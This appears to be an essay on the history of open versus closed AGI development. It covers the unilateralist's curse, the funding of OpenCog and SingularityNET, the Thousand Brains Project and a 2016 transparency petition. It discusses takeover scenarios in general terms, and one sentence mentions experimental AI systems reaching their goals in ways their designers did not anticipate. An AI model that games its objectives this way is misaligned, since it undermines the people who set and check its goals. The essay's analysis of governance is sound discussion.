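For this to work, the good builders have to stay ahead while giving their design away, so their lead would have to come from something else, such as money, talent or computers. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that democratic governments would win a race based on an open design because they had much greater resources than any other institution. In 2016, he expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions could afford. He thought governments could detect a secret project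 by its use of resources and its dealings with the outside world, and then shut it down.

Computing power is a real barrier for people who have only a design and must train the system themselves. It is a much lower barrier for people who can download a trained system, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Hibbard was writing about designs, so he was justified in treating computing power as a substantial barrier.

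On hard takeoff, he again predicted a gradual approach to human-level AI, during which people would get used to voice interfaces and household robots and start to argue about what was coming. He has been largely right so far, although household robots have been slower to arrive than voice interfaces. Yudkowsky and Goertzel doubted his further prediction that years or even decades would pass between human-level AI and an explosive rise in intelligence. This prediction matters more because outsiders would be trying to find flaws in a dangerous system during that period.

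Opponents of openness often compare AI with nuclear and biological weapons, whose details governments keep secret. Hibbard agreed that humanity had arguably benefited from that secrecy, but thought AI differed from these weapons in two ways. First, the weapons are good only for killing, so elites who use them lose wealth and legitimacy, whereas an elite could use AI selfishly and become richer and more powerful. Second, the owner of a powerful AI could use it to prevent anyone else from developing one, which the owner of a bomb is much less able to do.

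These are good reasons to fear a secret monopoly on AI. But if the first AGI can shut out all competitors, it also matters far more who launches first. A careless group that launches a week before the others may then determine the outcome for everyone, and Hibbard's good AIs would never get to compete with its AGI.

### Goertzel and Pitt on closed groups

Goertzel had his own reasons for fearing open AGI less than SIAI did. SIAI held that an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly architecture would probably become far more intelligent very quickly and end up with values that left no room for people. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) said this argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

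Two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Joel Pitt, his colleague at Novamente, explained why they thought open development was probably safer than closed. They said at the start that they had qualitative reasons for this intuition but would not argue for it rigorously.

They were sceptical of any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints", and they had a healthy respect for collective intelligence. Hibbard worried that builders would be selfish, but this objection also applies to unselfish builders, who can be wrong and, in a small group, may not notice.

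They also cited Raymond's line that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and said that closed software teams find it very hard to get the level of criticism that a public codebase attracts. Secrecy also keeps outside theorists from finding specific flaws in a design. They thought publishing only the theory of how to make an AGI friendly would not be enough, because building a system that conforms to the theory is a separate problem. SIAI had chosen roughly that middle course in 2001, when it published its thinking on Friendly AI but kept the future code private.

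Goertzel and Pitt's most distinctive argument was that secrecy may fail to keep an AGI project secure. Somebody could subvert the group's leaders, or an outside party could take the work by force. A member could also defect for money or power, or after an internal quarrel. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan had instead relied on engineers' ability to leave with the code as protection against a meddling board. A defection could be a safeguard or a failure, depending on who leaves and what they do next.

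They weighed these arguments against the risk that terrorists or other malevolent people would turn an open AGI project to destructive ends. They noted that a lot of dangerous technical knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because few of their members can turn published research into working systems. This is reassuring about papers and designs, but not about finished software, because someone else has already done the engineering.

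Goertzel and Pitt did not claim that the terrorism example proved much. They had no way to estimate how strong the effect was, and wrote that the considerations could not be balanced rigorously because too many assumptions were involved. They concluded that neither approach was a panacea.

### Anyone who can read the code can run it

Commenters on LessWrong answered such arguments with one that Yudkowsky had not used against Atkins or Reason. They argued that once the code of a nearly finished AGI is public, many parties decide separately whether to launch it, and the hastiest one wins. Supporters of openness replied that sharing keeps any one party from pulling far ahead, and that people can copy an unethical project and make an ethical version. Opponents pointed out that an ethical copy gives its users good software but doesn't stop anyone else from running the unethical one.

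The blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) makes the same objection with a story. Dr. Good discovers the principles of AI and publishes the results online, but waits to build a superintelligence until the safety work is complete. Dr. Amoral downloads the results and builds one without waiting. Hibbard replied by asking how anyone knows Dr. Good is good. The question is fair, but answering it would not prevent someone like Dr. Amoral from using the published results.

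A simple calculation shows how much the number of launchers matters. Suppose that *n* groups have the code, and that each has a probability *p* of launching it before it is safe. One group holds off with probability 1 − *p*. If the groups decide independently, all of them hold off with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one launches too early is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5%, the risk is 5% with one group and about 64% with twenty, even though no group is more careless than before. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*.

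| Situation | Groups able to launch | Chance for each group | Chance that at least one launches too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| One closed project | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Several secret projects | 5 | 5% | 23% |
| Published code, but few groups have the computers | 3 | 5% | 14% |
| Published code that anyone can run | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| The same, with groups rushing to beat one another | 20 | 10% | 88% |
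| The same, with reviewers catching most errors | 20 | 1% | 18% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived the same formula for a more general problem. In their model, every agent wants what is best for all, but each agent's estimate of an action's value contains a random error, and the action happens if even one estimate is high enough. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent will wrongly approve it about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents will do so about half the time. Twenty copies of Dr. Good would therefore be dangerous even without Dr. Amoral.

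The formula assumes that the groups' verdicts are independent, but in practice they would not be. If the groups all relied on the same safety tests and public discussion, they would tend to be right or wrong together. If all twenty always reach the same verdict, the risk stays at 5%. If they share a verdict half the time and otherwise decide alone, the risk is about 35%. An open project makes shared verdicts more likely, because a warning on a public list reaches everyone.

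Groups can also take this danger into account. A group that wants to launch, and knows that nineteen others have the code and are holding back, has good reason to suspect that it is mistaken. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that informal discussions of the curse often leave out that its victims are irrational, since they ignore this evidence. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best level of caution in one version of their model. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the value of acting is above zero, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate of 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four for one standard deviation. To bring the risk from twenty groups back down to 5%, each would have to cut its own chance of launching too early to about 0.25%. Careful groups might manage that, but the hastiest group, whose decision matters most,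 is the least likely to try.

Rivalry can have the opposite effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of two competitors racing to deploy AGI, finds that a greater fear of catastrophe can make a competitor launch sooner if it believes it is safer than its rival. Publishing the code could likewise prompt people who would otherwise have waited to launch, because they would know how many others could launch first.

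The risk also depends on takeoff speed. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the same formula for estimating the chance that at least one of a company's many AI systems causes a catastrophe, partly because developers may see a failed attempt and react. Groups with a published AGI could react too. If half of all premature launches failed visibly and harmlessly, and everyone stopped after the first such failure, the 64% would fall to 32%. In a hard takeoff, there might be no harmless failures to learn from.

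*Unequal computing power* lowers the risk by limiting how many groups can run the AGI. If only three of the twenty can afford to, the risk is about 14%, which is why Hibbard's claim about resources is so important to his case. But those three may not be the most careful, and more groups will be able to run it as computing gets cheaper.

Outside review reduces *p*, and the formula shows roughly how effective it would need to be. For openness to leave the world no worse off than a single closed project with a 5% risk, review would have to remove about 95% of each group's risk if twenty groups could launch, or about two-thirds if three could. Review also works better against some kinds of risk than others. One correction to a shared design can fix every copy whose owner installs it, but reviewers cannot correct a copy whose owner has secretly changed its goals.

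However, the comparison with a single closed project favors secrecy. Without publication there might be several secret projects, each with its own unreviewed mistakes, and the thieves and defectors Goertzel and Pitt describe could add more. Five such projects with a 5% risk each are more dangerous together than twenty open ones with a 1% risk each. So publishing a nearly finished AGI can multiply the danger, as the many-launchers argument holds, but whether it does depends on how many groups could have launched one anyway.

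Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studied a version of that question for AI models that can be used for both attack and defence. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something comparable by stealing it, building it themselves or using a competitor's release. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds about 50% of its full value to what defenders can expect to have a year later, but only about 39% to what attackers can. Hibbard had made the same point informally in 2003, when he said that secrecy would not keep the key algorithms from powerful organizations.

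Commey does not conclude that release is better. Release gives opportunistic attackers almost the full value of the released model, because they are unlikely to find a substitute, and nobody can recall the copies. In Commey's analysis, each of the four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The analysis also assumes that defenders can use what they receive to limit the damage. They might manage that against criminals with a hacking tool, but after a hard takeoff they would probably be too late.

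## How Novamente, OpenCog and SingularityNET paid for and shared early research

Goertzel kept his own AGI code private for most of the 2000s, though by 2012 he was defending open development. After Webmind collapsed in 2001, he co-founded Novamente LLC, which sold AI software and consulting and put some of the income into AGI. Novamente's design became the basis of the open-source project OpenCog and later of Hyperon, which Goertzel was still developing in 2026. These projects were always short of programmers and money. Publishing the work could attract programmers, but it made it harder to charge for the results.

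### The appeal of December 2004

On 21 December 2004, David Hart told the AGI list that Novamente's nonprofit arm, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), wanted to raise $80,000. The next day Goertzel forwarded the appeal to the SL4 list and explained that consulting brought in money far too slowly (Goertzel 2004, *Artificial General Intelligence Research*).

The $80,000 was for a milestone called M10, which AGIRI hoped to reach by the end of 2005. At M10, Novamente would control a character in a simulated world, talk to other characters and act on its surroundings. AGIRI also wanted capable programmers, both paid and volunteer. It expected to find larger research grants much more easily once M10 worked.

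Donors and volunteers could read a one-page description and an eight-page technical paper, and AGIRI promised a series of detailed books in 2005. Neither Hart nor Goertzel offered to publish the code. Novamente earned its income by putting parts of the system into products for customers, and it still called its AI engine proprietary in September 2008.

Goertzel also summarized readers' responses to the draft books. Some found the design too complicated, or thought the programmers had built in too many rules. Others doubted that its two main learning methods, one that searches for useful small programs and one that reasons with probabilities, would be enough. Goertzel answered that closely combining the two would almost surely be enough, if the combination could learn programs of 500 to 1,000 elements. This answer is usefully specific, but outsiders could only judge whether it sounded plausible,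 because only the team could run the experiment to test it.

Donors wanted to see the system do something exciting, but Goertzel needed a full-time team to get it to that point. Yudkowsky had expected the same kind of problem with volunteers. While Goertzel lacked that team, his programmers worked on customers' problems, which he said was "not the right way to build a thinking machine".

### OpenCog's code and its owners

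In January 2008, SIAI hired a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, to work on OpenCog. *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's website in early 2009, credits SIAI with most of the money and Novamente with most of the staff. The project's stated aim was to speed up the development of beneficial AGI, including by making safety tools and protocols.

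Nobody had produced the proof of safety that SIAI's 2004 rule required for dangerous projects. But OpenCog was very far from a working AGI, so SIAI may not have thought the rule applied.

The developers released the code in pieces. Its core was AtomSpace, a shared store of knowledge, and CogServer, which ran the algorithms that used it. Other components could plug in, including MOSES, which learns programs by a kind of evolution, and Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which reasons with uncertain knowledge. *preparing to move opencog to public VCS* (dae, 2008) proposed moving the code to a public repository by 23 May 2008, three days before a group of Google-funded students was due to start. A developer's blog post collected by Open Hub describes the rush, with Goertzel converting Novamente's documentation and three others tidying the code and removing "crufty and embarrassing bits". Adrian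 Tymes had told Yudkowsky in 2001 that publishing makes an author check his own work, and the planned release led the developers to check theirs before any outsider had looked at it.

Hart, who handled the licence, wrote to the developers' list as dave (2008) in favor of the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), a form of *copyleft*. An ordinary copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a program, but whoever distributes a changed version must supply its source code on the same terms. A company can avoid this by keeping its version on its own servers and selling access over the internet, since it never distributes the program. The AGPL requires such a company to offer the source code to people who use the program over a network. Hart also wanted an exception that would let people attach modules under other licences, much as in Yudkowsky's plan for Aicore.

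Hart proposed that contributors keep the copyright in their work and also grant it to SIAI. SIAI could then use *dual licensing*, offering the core on different terms to Novamente and other companies that wanted to use it in proprietary products. In May, in *preparing to move opencog to public VCS*, dave told the developers to mark the work SIAI had paid for as SIAI's copyright and everything else as Novamente's.

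Companies often use dual licensing, which can fund work that everyone gets to use, but the terms here favored Novamente. With SIAI's agreement, the company could put a volunteer's improvement into a closed product, while the volunteer could use Novamente's code only under the AGPL. Goertzel was Novamente's chief executive and SIAI's director of research at the same time, so he would have had an interest on both sides of any such deal.

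Nil (2009), in *MOSES integrated*, reported in March that MOSES was working inside OpenCog but that many of its files had no licence. Outsiders could read those files without knowing whether they were allowed to reuse them. Goertzel said the files needed a licence, and Pitt asked whether the team had the right to change any licence MOSES already had.

Google paid eleven students to work on OpenCog and its sister project OpenBiomind in the summer of 2008. According to Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), the most successful students took on work that they could finish in a summer and that was useful by itself. Filip Maric gave an existing English parser a faster core algorithm for finding the best reading of a sentence. Two others improved a toolkit for analysing biological data. These results support what the list member Reason had told Yudkowsky in 2001, that outsiders could build components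 once somebody had specified them. But the parser and the toolkit were already separate programs. PLN was much more central to the design, and the student who worked on moving it out of a proprietary codebase worked alongside Pitt, whom SIAI was paying.

### An outsider tries to run it

Around 2011, a programmer complained on LessWrong that OpenCog was open source in name only. He had downloaded the code in November 2009 and found much of it empty, with comments explaining that Novamente had not yet released the missing parts. He accused Goertzel of holding back key components until someone paid for them. He had seen no active developers from outside the team, and thought he could contribute only by getting hired or joining the inner circle.

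One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusations spurious. He said the team had released all the major features as it ported and cleaned them up during 2008 and 2009. He added that Novamente had built some other features in a hurry for commercial contracts, and that rewriting them was now easier than releasing them. Another developer said that OpenCog needed no proprietary additions and was already better than the Novamente code it came from. He found no trace of the programmer on the mailing list. The programmer replied that he had never written to it because he expected condescending answers from people whose own copies worked. He accepted that things might have improved since 2009, and both sides apologized for their tone.

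The developers were probably right that nobody was withholding the code as leverage. Google's 2008 post already describes PLN's move into OpenCog, and MOSES followed in March 2009. But the developers also conceded that the code was hard to use. They got many emails from people who couldn't compile the program. Running the virtual pet took two computers, or one set up to act as two, because half of the software needed Linux and the other half needed Windows. One developer said the interface for building a new character was very hard to understand.

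An interested programmer had the source code but gave up before he could run it, which is a problem for the many-eyes argument. Writing instructions and answering emails take staff time, and the developer who listed these difficulties said that few people could work on OpenCog full time. Most of the others funded their time through contracts that did not always help the project.

### Why nobody builds a useful component

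Suppose a reasoning component costs $100,000 to build and would be worth $30,000 to each of ten research groups. Together they would get $300,000 of value for $100,000. But a group that built it alone and gave it away would lose $70,000, so no group would do it.

The groups could split the cost, paying $10,000 each and coming out $20,000 ahead. However, every group can see that if it refuses and the other nine pay anyway, it gets the component for free and gains $30,000. A fundraiser could make refusing pointless by promising to return the money unless all ten pay, but then one group that won't or can't pay can stop the project.

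A group can also keep its code private and sell copies to the other nine. At $20,000 each, it takes in $180,000 and makes a healthy profit, and each buyer still gains $10,000. This is a legitimate financial argument for closed development, unrelated to safety. But the plan requires customers, and in the 2000s few people wanted to buy pieces of an unfinished AGI.

An open project therefore has to find about $70,000 from somewhere else.

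| How the builder pays for the component | Builder's own share of the $100,000 | Builder's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | $100,000 | −$70,000 |
| Ten groups split the cost | $10,000 | +$20,000 |
| Nine groups split it and one refuses | $11,111 | +$18,889 |
| A consulting client pays $80,000 | $20,000 | +$10,000 |
| Five companies pay $15,000 each for proprietary licences | $25,000 | +$5,000 |
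| A government adds nine dollars to each of the builder's | $10,000 | +$20,000 |

Some free-riders do much more damage than others. A student who downloads the component and never contributes costs the builder almost nothing, and may report a bug or later join the project. A rival company can take the income that would have paid for the next component. If the builder's $30,000 of value came from consulting, and a rival uses the published code to win half the contracts, the component is worth only $15,000 to the builder, and the shortfall grows from $70,000 to $85,000.

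Copyleft does not bring in money, but it stops a rival from selling an improved version of the software while keeping the improvements to itself. The ordinary licence does not require developers to share their changes when they offer the software as an internet service, but the AGPL does. Some developers were happy to build such services on NuPIC, open-source software from Numenta, a company that develops AI based on theories of the brain, as long as they did not have to share their changes. Numenta therefore decided to move NuPIC to the AGPL.

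Copyleft protects code but not ideas. A company could read Novamente's books and write its own program from scratch without owing Novamente anything. Patents do cover some ideas, but a small project can seldom afford to sue. Publishing an idea at least makes it harder for others to patent it later. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, later made it possible to copy some of a system's abilities without its code or design.

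### Consulting and credit

Consulting kept Novamente in business, and its customers shaped the research. In the example, a client who pays $80,000 of a component's cost also decides what it does. In 2010 Goertzel estimated that his colleagues had implemented about 40% of the design, but said they had mostly chosen the parts useful in Novamente's applications. OpenCog's summary of its history lists robots, finance, genomics and a virtual dog that played fetch as "side quests".

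Projects without customers could offer volunteers credit or a share of future profits. To do this, a project has to record who did what and decide what it was worth, long before there are any profits. A week's work on a parser may turn out to be worth more than the founder's whole theory, or nothing. Volunteers also have to believe there will be profits.

Yan King Yin ran into some of this with Genifer, a small logic-based AGI project. Genifer had a theory book, under the AGPL, that several people could write together. In September 2012, Yan asked the project's list and the AGI list for help with two tasks that might each take a few weeks (*wanted*, Yan 2012). One was a grammar for simple English that began with five rules. Matt Mahoney, a regular on the lists, asked what the project's goals were and how anyone would know if it was meeting them. He assumed that the pay was recognition rather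 than play money or real money, and said that this made the goals more important. Yan replied that Genifer might improve search engine results, but did not address pay.

Mahoney also complained that several years of work had produced only slides about logic and a couple of toy programs. He thought that only he, Yan and one other member, Ivan Vodišek, were still taking part, though a previously silent reader then spoke up. Vodišek volunteered a parser. Five days after his appeal, Yan reported that the prototype could parse "John loves Mary".

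In the same thread Vodišek said he would not dare to run an autonomous AI, because one small mistake could be disastrous. Mahoney replied that there was no risk of their group building anything dangerous. He said the world paid people $70 trillion a year for work that machines could not do, and he thought replacing them would take years of global effort. This was a fair description of Genifer, but Mahoney was estimating the cost of automating the whole economy, and an AI could do a lot of harm long before that. His reassurance also depends on the project staying poor, and if a lack of money is an open project's only safeguard, each successful appeal for funds makes it a little less safe.

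### Matching grants and Jeffrey Epstein

OpenCog had steadier support in Hong Kong. In June 2011 Goertzel told Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, that the Hong Kong government and Novamente were jointly funding a two-year project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. OpenCog would control a character in a game world made of blocks, modelled on Minecraft. Goertzel hoped that a game company would put the character into a product, which would earn money for more research and give the AI millions of players to learn from. He had considered a virtual preschool instead, but simulating sand and modelling clay would have taken too much of the budget.

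Hong Kong's grants also required private money. Goertzel told The Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026) that if his side put in about $25,000, the government would add nine times as much. At that rate, a group in the example could get the $100,000 component for $10,000 of its own, and would gain by building it even if everyone else used it without paying. The match also makes small donors very valuable, because each dollar they give brings in nine from the government.

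One of those donors was the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who in 2008 had entered a plea deal in Florida that included a charge involving a minor. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel put Epstein's support for his work at about $360,000 between 2001 and 2016. The largest item was roughly $100,000 for a research fellowship at the University of New Mexico in 2001. Another $100,000, paid in three installments from 2013 to 2015, supplied the private share of Hong Kong grants for OpenCog. In *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, Mycroft used files released by the US Justice Department to identify at least US$113,000 in support for OpenCog. That money helped secure at least HK$8.9 million (about US$1.1 million) in government grants.

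Goertzel wrote that about $100,000 of the total came after Epstein's 2008 sentencing and the rest before. His own year-by-year list puts most of the money after the sentencing, with about $260,000 dated 2009 or later. He said that he had believed Epstein's account of the case and failed to do due diligence, and that he deeply regretted dealing with him. Mycroft reported no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

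Goertzel told The Beachcomber that Epstein had been willing to give "without a lot of paperwork or strings attached". According to Goertzel, Epstein never tried to control the research. A donor to an open-source project can't buy exclusive use of the software, so a donor who wants something in return may seek some other benefit. Goertzel now thinks that Epstein partly wanted to look respectable by associating with scientists. For instance, Epstein gave $25,000 to an AI laboratory in Ethiopia largely because he wanted to issue a press release about it.

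Anyone could inspect OpenCog's code, but the code did not show who paid for it. To object to a donor, contributors need to see a project's accounts. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan called for publishing such accounts, though for a different reason.

### The $25 million estimate

In 2010 Goertzel had just finished a 900-page draft about his design, by then called CogPrime, and he estimated what it would cost to build at a good speed. He wanted 33 people. Ten would program the AI itself, fifteen would work on infrastructure, robots and virtual worlds, and the rest would test, document and manage. At $130,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office. Five years would cost $25 million, or between $10 million and $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China.

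He expected to get an "AGI toddler" for that, meaning a system with roughly the general abilities of a small child in a virtual or robotic body. He thought it might take three to eight years. He knew several people rich enough to pay for it, but they wanted more confidence that it would work, and he doubted that a 900-page book would convince them. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as striking as Sputnik. He had said much the same on the SL4 mailing list in 2004.

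One reader of the estimate was glad that Goertzel lacked the money, because nobody had yet worked out how to make an AGI friendly. Another asked whether criminals might use his published design first. Goertzel answered that people with the skill to build such things seldom want mass destruction, and that good builders could succeed before bad ones, which was also Hibbard's argument.

A proposal for CogPrime from about 2013 raised the price to $80 million, for 80 people working for eight years. The cost per person was about the same, but the project needed nearly four times as much labour. It may have covered more than the toddler. Software estimates often grow like this, but the increase suggests that the investors of 2010 had been sensible to hesitate.

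The Beachcomber reported in 2026 that Goertzel had raised many tens of millions of dollars for his AI projects over 17 years, perhaps as much as $50 million. That is up to twice what he had asked for in 2010, but it averages at most about $3 million a year spread over many projects, and he had wanted $5 million a year for one. So his estimate was never properly tested, but a lack of money can't fully explain the delay.

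Goertzel still emphasizes the importance of money, recalling that AGI was an obscure corner of science for most of his career and that raising funds for it was extremely hard. In 2026 he said that he and his colleagues had worked on theory and prototypes for decades and had begun only in the previous few years to build infrastructure that could run the design at the necessary scale.

OpenCog's maintainers now describe the original framework's main repository as largely obsolete, with some code that no longer compiles and some tests that fail. They still support AtomSpace, CogServer and the English parser. Open source had an advantage over Novamente's earlier arrangement, because other people could keep the pieces they found useful when the money or the interest ran out.

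### Tokens instead of donors

In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, which offered a new way to charge for open work. Developers would put AI services on a shared network, and customers would pay with digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The code could be free because customers would pay to use the services. Early buyers of tokens would also profit if demand for them grew. This is like the profit share that small projects such as Genifer could hardly offer, except that holders can sell their tokens at once.

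SingularityNET sold its first tokens in December 2017 and raised about $36 million in roughly a minute. This was more than Goertzel's whole 2010 budget, and it came without a Sputnik-like event to spur funding. People could buy tokens because they expected to resell them at a higher price, even if they doubted that CogPrime would work. SingularityNET had to use the money to build a marketplace as well as an AGI, and the value of any tokens it kept rose and fell with the cryptocurrency market, regardless of what the researchers achieved.

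In March 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol announced the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance and a plan to merge their tokens. Ocean left in October 2025. Fetch.ai accused it of converting and selling tokens meant for its community, and Ocean denied wrongdoing. Anyone could see the transactions on a public ledger, but the former partners still disagreed about who had been entitled to make them. A public record lets outsiders check what happened, but someone still has to write the rules beforehand and be able to enforce them.

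Token money let Goertzel offer funding on the mailing lists, where he had asked for it twenty years earlier. In October 2024, in *Grants for developing AI code in MeTTa language*, he offered the OpenCog list grants for work on Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog (Goertzel, 2024). MeTTa is Hyperon's programming language.

By 2026 Goertzel was setting up another organization, OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"). *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* divides it into two parts. The OpenBGI Foundation is to look after the mission and the open-source code, including Hyperon. OpenBGI Labs is to make money through joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance are to supply distribution and, where necessary, tokens. Goertzel was still looking for managers, researchers and investors, and said that the organization he needed did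 not yet exist. He thought human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, or might easily take three or four years.

The division resembles the one in 2008, when a charity paid for open code and a company sold applications of it. The main addition is a promise that the Foundation's control over the mission will be irrevocable. Goertzel wrote that nobody should be trusted with the first human-level AGI, "including my own sweet self". He did not explain who would choose the Foundation's leaders or how anyone could remove them, and the promise offers little assurance until he does. If the Labs earn most of the money, the Foundation may find it hard to refuse them.

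He also offered a commercial argument for openness that had barely existed in 2004. He expects governments, hospitals and large companies to avoid AGI software that they can't audit, or that a new owner could redirect after an acquisition. If enough of them insist on openness, companies can charge for it, and the free-riding problem shrinks. But a closed supplier could give these buyers much of what they want by letting them inspect the code under contract, without releasing it to everyone.

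On safety, Goertzel was more confident than in 2012, when he and Pitt wrote that nobody could balance the risks rigorously. He now said that a rational analysis "pretty quickly" shows proprietary AGI in a geopolitical arms race to be much riskier than open AGI. His evidence was that commercial pressure had changed the leading AI companies. This is a reason to distrust closed companies, but it has little bearing on how many people would misuse an open AGI.

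### The Thousand Brains Project

Numenta's licensing became more permissive when donors covered the costs of its open-source work. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta in 2024, is building a system called Monty, based on co-founder Jeff Hawkins's theory that the brain's outer layer consists of thousands of similar units, each of which learns its own models of the world. The Gates Foundation has been among the project's funders. NuPIC had a strict copyleft licence, but Monty has the MIT licence, which lets companies use the code in closed products and keep their changes private. This doesn't reduce the income of a project funded by donations, and it may even count as a success if the aim is to spread the technology.

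Viviane Clay, one of the project's leaders, explained in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a discussion on the project's forum, that Numenta had promised not to enforce its patents on the work behind Monty. The team will keep patenting new findings under the same promise to defend the project and its users against legal attacks. This is simpler than Yudkowsky's "patentleft" licence, but filing patents costs money.

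Clay's reasons for openness were mostly about safety. She thought it unrealistic to expect one well-meaning group to keep control of a powerful technology, since people who want to do harm will find a way to do it. She argued that it was better to let everyone study the technology and develop defences. The project publishes its code and training data so that others can find bugs and repeat the results. It also publishes recordings of research meetings well before Monty can do what the team is discussing, which gives safety researchers and policymakers a head start. Publishing this early seems to help imitators only if the project is competing with them.

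She added that Monty needs far less money and computing power than a large language model. This makes it easier for independent researchers to check her team's claims. It also removes the cost barrier that Hibbard relied on, so many more groups could launch Monty if it became dangerous.

A member called ash objected that people had made the same case for earlier open technologies. Ash said that mainly the best-funded organizations had adopted face recognition, that voice and video fakes had helped criminals, and that image generators had ended people's careers. Ash thought Monty's intended use in robots made things worse, because almost anyone can rent a powerful server for a few hours but hardly anyone has a factory and a supply chain. Free software would therefore be most useful to the companies that already had both.

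Clay accepted that many uses of Monty would need hardware that most people can't get. She answered that someone would build such machines anyway, because the brain is already a blueprint, and that Monty was nowhere near replacing anyone's job. This is a reasonable defence of releasing the present version, but it doesn't settle what the project should do with a much more capable one. ash had said from the start that the objection was to the long-term goals.

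Another member thought the developers could steer people who had copied the code. He had co-founded an open-source modification of a video game in 2013, and more than a hundred communities came to run their own versions. Some made changes that spoiled the game for players. He began putting corrections into the same updates as popular new features, and most communities accepted them. This method could work for safety fixes as long as the original team stays ahead and users want its updates. But the communities that disliked his corrections refused them, and with a dangerous AI, a few refusals could be enough to cause a disaster.

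Ash then suggested a compromise between publishing a capable model and keeping it secret. The developers could prove that it worked and publish the results, but release the model only after someone else had begun to profit from a similar one. Companies would have less reason to invest in secret versions, because a free one could appear as soon as they made money. The release would also add less risk by then, since a comparable system would already be in use. But outsiders could not inspect the model while it was the only one of its kind, and ash expected the companies to treat the plan as "a declaration of war".

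## The 2016 petition for transparent AI

Goertzel and the Thousand Brains Project controlled only their own code. In March 2016, Goertzel and Hibbard tried to persuade everyone else to be open, including the largest companies and governments. They made their case in an H+ Magazine article, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and in a petition with the same title. Their co-authors were Nick Baladis, a business student at MIT, Hruy Tsegaye, a writer and software project leader in Addis Ababa, and David Hanson, who ran the robot maker Hanson Robotics.

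Hibbard had asked for less five months earlier. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), he accepted that companies such as Google had valid reasons for keeping secrets, and he wanted to balance them against the public's interest in knowing what AI was doing.

### What the petition demanded

The petition's signers agreed that advanced AI "should be developed and deployed in a transparent and open way". In the article, Goertzel and colleagues asked for transparency about what AI is used for and how it works. They did not specify which documents a company or government would have to publish or how large a project had to be before the duty applied, and they proposed no penalty for refusing.

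They left these questions open on purpose. Hibbard (2016) told a correspondent on another mailing list that they only wanted to show public support for transparency, so that an informed public could later decide what restrictions to impose. He guessed that inspectors would monitor projects according to their computing power, much as governments treat weapons and banks according to their size. He described his political instincts as somewhat libertarian, but thought a fully libertarian approach to AI would end in disaster.

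The article gives several reasons for openness. Programmers everywhere could look for flaws, as they do in Linux. This scrutiny was necessary because experimental AI systems had already reached their goals in ways their designers had not anticipated. People who knew that an internet service was using AI to sell them products or political candidates could resist it, and people who knew about military uses could press for treaties. People could also object if a company falling behind in the race risked their safety. Programmers in poor countries could adapt the technology to local needs without pirating it or waiting for a corporation to find that profitable. Another hope was that people would fear AI less if they knew more about it.

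Most of these reasons don't require anyone to release code. A company can disclose that it sells political persuasion, and an army can disclose that it uses AI to choose targets, without giving anyone a copy of the system. Adapting the software in Addis Ababa does require a copy, and so does the most thorough search for flaws. But signers could not support only some of the demands.

iCog Labs, an AI firm in Addis Ababa that worked with Goertzel, built the petition and put it online. It's unclear how many people signed, because the petition's page now displays only unprocessed template code in place of the signatures, and no total seems to survive elsewhere.

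### Krakovna's distinction

Hibbard also started a Google group, *Transparent_AI*, which he hoped would grow into a movement. Anyone could read it or join, and he especially wanted young people to join. On 15 March, in a post titled *Getting the word out about the petition*, he asked members to share the link. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, replied the same day. She thanked him but said it was "suboptimal" to ask for transparency and for open-source advanced AI in the same proposal.

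Krakovna thought that transparency about what AI is for and how it works was very important. But she thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, because laypeople could do harm with buggy code and bad actors could use code that had no safeguards against them. She added that a researcher at OpenAI, which was then three months old, had said the company was not obliged to share everything.

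Hibbard answered the next day with a link to a longer defence, and the thread ended there, after three messages.

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant with ten million users, and a political party secretly pays the company to nudge those users towards a candidate. The table compares what three kinds of people would gain as the company published more.

| What the company publishes | A citizen | A safety researcher | A hostile group |
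|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the assistant and what its owners tell it to promote | Learns about the nudging and can complain or switch to another assistant | Knows what to test for | Learns that somebody sells this service |
| How it works, including its design, training methods and test results | Gains little directly, but can ask an expert | Can judge whether the company's tests were good enough | Learns which methods work, but must still build and train a system |
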